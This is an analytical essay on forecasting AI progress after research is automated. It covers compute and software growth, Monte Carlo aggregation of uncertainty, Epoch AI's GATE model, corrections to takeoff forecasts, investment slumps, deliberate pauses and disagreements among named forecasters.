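Hardly anyone has studied how hard particular technologies are to develop. Epoch AI argues for doing so, partly on the basis of past successes. Besides Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculations, it cites Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying signals around the world with three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years before anyone did it.

Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could do so at least as fast, even if nobody can predict their methods. If the calculation shows that expert-level AIs probably couldn't develop it that quickly, people can at least argue about which extra abilities AI would need.

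This reasoning is sound, but it shows only the longest a technology would take, given enough resources and people willing to build it. A more capable AI might find a much quicker route that no human engineer has considered. Binder's solar design likewise doesn't set a maximum speed, since a better design could be faster.

Epoch AI wants such studies to vary their assumptions about AI, for example by estimating how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if AIs worked a hundred times faster than people. Separating thinking time from testing time would also help forecasting. If a project takes people ten years, and four of those go to experiments that can't run any faster, making the thinking a hundred times faster would still leave slightly more than four years of work.

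### What a movable limit is worth to a forecaster

Suppose an automated economy doubles every year with present methods, and new technology would let it double every month. Without the new technology, output grows tenfold in 3.3 years. If the technology is ready after two years and spreads immediately, tenfold growth takes 2.1 years. If it is ready after one year, tenfold growth takes 1.2 years. In both cases, a twelvefold increase in the speed limit shortens the time to tenfold output by less than a factor of three.

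The size of the economy is much harder to predict. After five years, output is 32 times as large without the new technology, but with it, output would be billions of times as large if nothing else limited growth. Today's limits are useful for forecasting output until the new technology is ready. After that, the forecast depends mostly on when the technology arrives.

New energy systems also have to start small. Growing from one gigawatt to the world's current 18 terawatts takes about 14 doublings, which would take seven and a half months at 16 days per doubling, or 14 months at one month per doubling. Once the first gigawatt was running, a forecaster could measure the doubling time and still have months before the new system dominated the world's energy supply.

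Limits on total size may be more useful for forecasting than limits on speed. Covering all land with Binder's panels would supply about 330 times the power the world uses now, however quickly robots could install them. If power grew 32-fold in five years with present methods and reached that ceiling with new ones, the two outcomes would differ by only about a factor of ten. The actual maximum could be well above or below this ceiling, because nuclear fusion or panels in space could raise it and people are unlikely to allow panels on all land.

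## Combining the parts and comparing late-stage with early-stage uncertainty

A full late-stage forecast has to combine estimates for chips, research, software and industry. Some of these estimates are much more certain than others, and the least certain one largely determines how wide the forecast's range is.

### The order of work

1. **Choose a quantity and a horizon.** Effective compute three years after AI takes over research needs a different forecast from the date when AI can do any remote job.
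2. **Forecast physical compute** from chip orders, factories under construction and power supply.
3. **Decide how far scarce compute limits research.** This determines how much automated researchers can achieve on the available chips.
4. **Add the software loop**, including its returns to research, its shortest possible round and its ceiling.
5. **Add automated industry if the horizon is long enough.** Over three years it adds little, because new factories and power plants take most of that time to build.
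6. **Sample the uncertain values many times.** In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. A tenth of the results fall below the 10th percentile and a tenth above the 90th.

Industrial growth matters most in a ten-year forecast. At the slowest and fastest of Binder's growth rates, 0.32 and 2 a year, output would grow 25-fold or 485 million-fold in ten years. But if energy use rose in step with output, within about three years the faster economy would need more power than solar panels on all the world's land could supply. That limit would narrow the ten-year range to about 25- to 330-fold.

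### Three years after AI automates research

Suppose physical compute grows between 2- and 3.5-fold a year, reaching 8 to 43 times its starting level after three years, and software efficiency rises between tenfold and a millionfold over the same three years. The software figures are only illustrative. The low one is slower than the recent pace, to allow for a software loop that fails to sustain itself, and the high one is where the rapid scenario in the first section begins.

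Multiplying physical compute by software efficiency gives effective compute. If each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, multiplying the two low figures gives a result that is too low, because both are unlikely to be low at once. When the errors are independent, the squared widths of the ranges add up on a logarithmic scale. Measured in powers of ten, the range for physical compute is 0.73 wide and the range for software is 5 wide, so the combined width is

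√(0.73² + 5²) = 5.05.

Effective compute therefore grows between about 170-fold and 20 million-fold, a spread of about 113,000-fold. Physical compute accounts for only 2% of the combined variance. A perfect chip forecast would reduce the spread to 100,000-fold, while a perfect software forecast would reduce it to 5.4-fold.

The result is very different if compute tightly limits research. Automated researchers then spend most of their time waiting for experiments, so suppose that software grows at most fivefold a year, the faster of the recent estimates, or 125-fold in three years. With the low end still at tenfold, effective compute grows between about 140-fold and 3,000-fold. The high end is 21 times the low end, and physical compute accounts for 31% of the variance.

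The low ends of the two forecasts are almost the same because a tight limit rules out explosive outcomes but not disappointing ones.

Nobody knows how tight the limit is, so a simulation should include runs from each case. The table shows how the result changes with the share of runs from each.

| Chance that the limit is loose | 90th percentile of effective compute | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 21 |
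| 10% | 5,700 | 39 |
| 20% | 59,000 | 400 |
| 50% | 2.7 million | 18,000 |
| 100% | 20 million | 113,000 |

Raising the chance of a loose limit from 10% to 20% makes the spread ten times as wide. Scarce compute makes effective compute reasonably predictable only if a forecaster is about 90% sure that the shortage will hold research back, and estimates of the elasticity of substitution conflict too much to justify that confidence.

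### Comparing ratios with years

An early-stage forecast can assume the same chips, with software efficiency growing three- to fivefold a year. The table compares this forecast with the late-stage cases. The dates assume each path grows at a steady rate.

| Forecast | Effective compute after 3 years | Spread | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 350 to 3,400 | 10 | 2.6 to 3.5 | 1.0 |
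| Late stage, tight limit | 140 to 3,000 | 21 | 2.6 to 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Late stage, loose limit | 170 to 20 million | 113,000 | 1.2 to 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Late stage, loose limit, no fizzle | 17,000 to 20 million | 1,200 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, software improves at least a thousandfold. The spread is still more than 100 times as wide as in the early stage, but the date is slightly more certain. A forecaster could therefore call this late stage much harder to predict or a little easier, depending on the measure.

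In the other two late-stage cases, the forecast is worse by both measures. But the range in the early-stage row is probably too narrow, because even people who follow AI closely did not expect METR to find that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

Forecasts of milestones show a similar disagreement. Lifland's December 2025 forecasts of the time until the Automated Coder and the time from then to superintelligence had almost equal relative spreads. But the first range covered 57 years, while the second, based on the curve fitted earlier, covered fewer than 13.

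The better measure depends on what the forecast is for. A government that needs two years to pass a law mainly needs to know when AI will reach a given capability level. A company preparing safety tests for next year's AI needs to know how capable that AI will be, so a large error in the predicted level matters even if AI reaches that level just a few months later.

### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

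Integrated models do much of this combining automatically. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, has three connected parts. The first converts spending into chips and better software. The second converts the resulting effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. The third converts that work into economic output, some of which pays for more chips. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, counting future consumption for less than present consumption.

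With default settings, the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of the world's output. That is 66 times the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies actually spent on capital that year (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains why the planner spends so much. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that. If AI captured all of it, reaching full automation six months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion.

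No one could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. GATE makes fast expansion more expensive, but it doesn't explicitly model the supply of electricity or the capacity of chip factories. A planner in the model can expand faster by paying more, but in reality money alone doesn't make a half-built factory produce chips. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI calls the $25 trillion figure dubious, partly because investors would rather expand in steps.

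Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic. Assuming that AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research barely changed the model's predicted investment for 2025. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of work reduced the prediction to about 15% of world output, which is still trillions of dollars too high. They couldn't identify the main cause of the gap, and they consider the model's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

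Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They may be right, but as they acknowledge, investors may also know about obstacles that the model leaves out. The need for robots may be one such obstacle, since Epoch AI says that in the model, AI without a body can replace human workers in every task.

GATE is more useful for studying which assumptions matter. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that the brakes they added did so little to prevent faster growth. With all three brakes, including one that stops workers from moving to other tasks, the modeled economy still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

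Models like GATE often predict that growth levels off after full automation, which would make the late stage easy to forecast. But GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI. Its technical paper says that including such progress would often make growth accelerate without limit, which is difficult to analyse in this kind of model. The predicted steady growth may therefore result from this omission.

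### Correcting the AI Futures Model

In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead writes that takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely after allowing for the automation of hardware research. He expects unknown sequential steps to lengthen mostly the shortest takeoffs. His simulations account for both effects through the maximum lengths and six-month minimum described earlier.

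We can illustrate how much such corrections matter by applying them to the curve fitted earlier to the model's unadjusted takeoff probabilities from December 2025. This is only an illustration because that curve uses Lifland's parameters and ends at superintelligence, while Halstead's forecast ends at AI that matches top experts.

| Correction | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
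| None | 2.7 months | 93 years | about 400 |
| Minimum only | 4 months | 93 years | about 280 |
| Maximum only | 2.7 months | 10 years | 45 |
| Both | 4 months | 10 years | 30 |

Most of the narrowing in the forecast comes from taking the maximum, because automated hardware research and production would eventually get a stalled software loop moving again. This supports the predictability claim, but for a different reason than the usual one, which is that physical industry is slow. The long delays would return to the forecast if chip factories or regulation held industry back.

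A forecaster can also update a Monte Carlo model by discarding the runs that don't match new evidence. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by that month. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the date later, because progress had been speeding up faster than that in most of the runs they had kept. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

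However, discarding runs works well only if the model is roughly right. Very few runs had produced an acceleration that large, so the filtered forecast relies on unusual combinations of parameters. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

### Common mistakes

People sometimes use a maximum, such as one of Binder's growth rates, as a forecast. If a growth rate is given without a probability that actual growth will be lower, it is probably a maximum.

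The scarcest input in chipmaking has changed several times in under two years, so it is also a mistake to assume that today's bottleneck will last. A forecast for 2030 that depends on a single scarce component should cover what would happen if that component became plentiful.

Errors in different inputs are also often related. If research depends on experiments, a chip shortage both reduces physical compute and slows software progress. In the example with a tight limit, the spread rises from 21 to 67 if the two errors always go in the same direction. When splitting a forecast into more parts keeps making the total look more certain, the forecaster has often treated related errors as independent.

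Finally, a forecast stated only in "years after automation" leaves out uncertainty about the starting date. The three years in the worked example would end in 2030 if they began in 2027, but in 2043 if they began in 2040.

### Money and deliberate pauses

Investors can slow the growth of compute even when nothing physical limits it. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Forecasters expected that spending to roughly double in 2026. In Wachter and Wachter's model, each sudden boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They consider a two-year period with a 50% chance of another boom each year. If the chances are independent, there is a 25% chance of no boom and a 25% chance of two, which would raise productivity 7.3-fold. Companies have to order factories and power plants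 before they know how many booms will happen.

The worked example leaves out a slump in spending. If a slump held the growth of physical compute to 1.5-fold a year, compute would reach only 3.4 times its starting level after three years, less than half of the example's low figure. Existing orders would probably limit the slowdown at first. A forecaster should give a slump its own probability, because one bad year on the stock market could affect chip factories, power plants and research budgets at the same time.

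*The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) covers whether AI is a bubble and whether AI will start improving itself without human help in 2027. These outcomes could affect each other. Rapid self-improvement might produce the profits that investors hope for, while a crash could leave researchers without the chips they need to achieve it.

Companies or governments could also slow AI on purpose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified in August that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Their supporting documents had implied otherwise, although some of the forecasters were already making that assumption. The published ranges therefore leave out the chance of a pause, which would lengthen timelines, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

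If a pause stopped all growth in effective compute for six months during the three-year example, it would delay every later milestone by six months. In the loose case, effective compute after three years would be 2.4 times lower than without the pause on the slowest path, and 16 times lower on the fastest.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, proposes a narrower pause. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI companies should stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If chip production continued during the pause, the growth of effective compute would depend largely on physical compute. This would match the late stage that the predictability claim describes, but it would result from a decision, and forecasters couldn't use construction schedules to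 predict how long it would last. A one-year pause would also leave researchers with 2 to 3.5 times as many chips when the software loop restarted.

### How far informed forecasters disagree

In November 2026, people who had studied the question closely still gave very different forecasts. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year without a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030.

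Much of the disagreement in the debate that Patel published on 27 November concerns the late stage. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel reports that they didn't consider this a huge difference, and that both thought the situation serious enough to need a realistic plan.

Their expected dates are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These aren't quite the same milestone, but two forecasters can differ moderately on the chance of an early explosion and still have medians more than a decade apart.

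Kokotajlo thinks it likely that AI will soon automate all AI research and that progress will then speed up a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be that confident. Better figures for turbines or chip factories wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips.

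Physical limits mattered more in the case for slow progress that Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu made to Patel in 2025. Besiroglu estimated that each major new ability had required about a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, and that energy and chip production would allow perhaps another 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. That would be enough for only about one more such ability before growth in compute became very expensive. At the time, Erdil expected that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does in around 2045.

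This argument uses physical bottlenecks to forecast the early stage, when people still do the research. Counting chips is already useful for forecasting if Besiroglu's pattern holds, but it would give a date much too late if software can replace most of the missing compute.

Some of the disagreement should become easier to judge by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, whereas Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.
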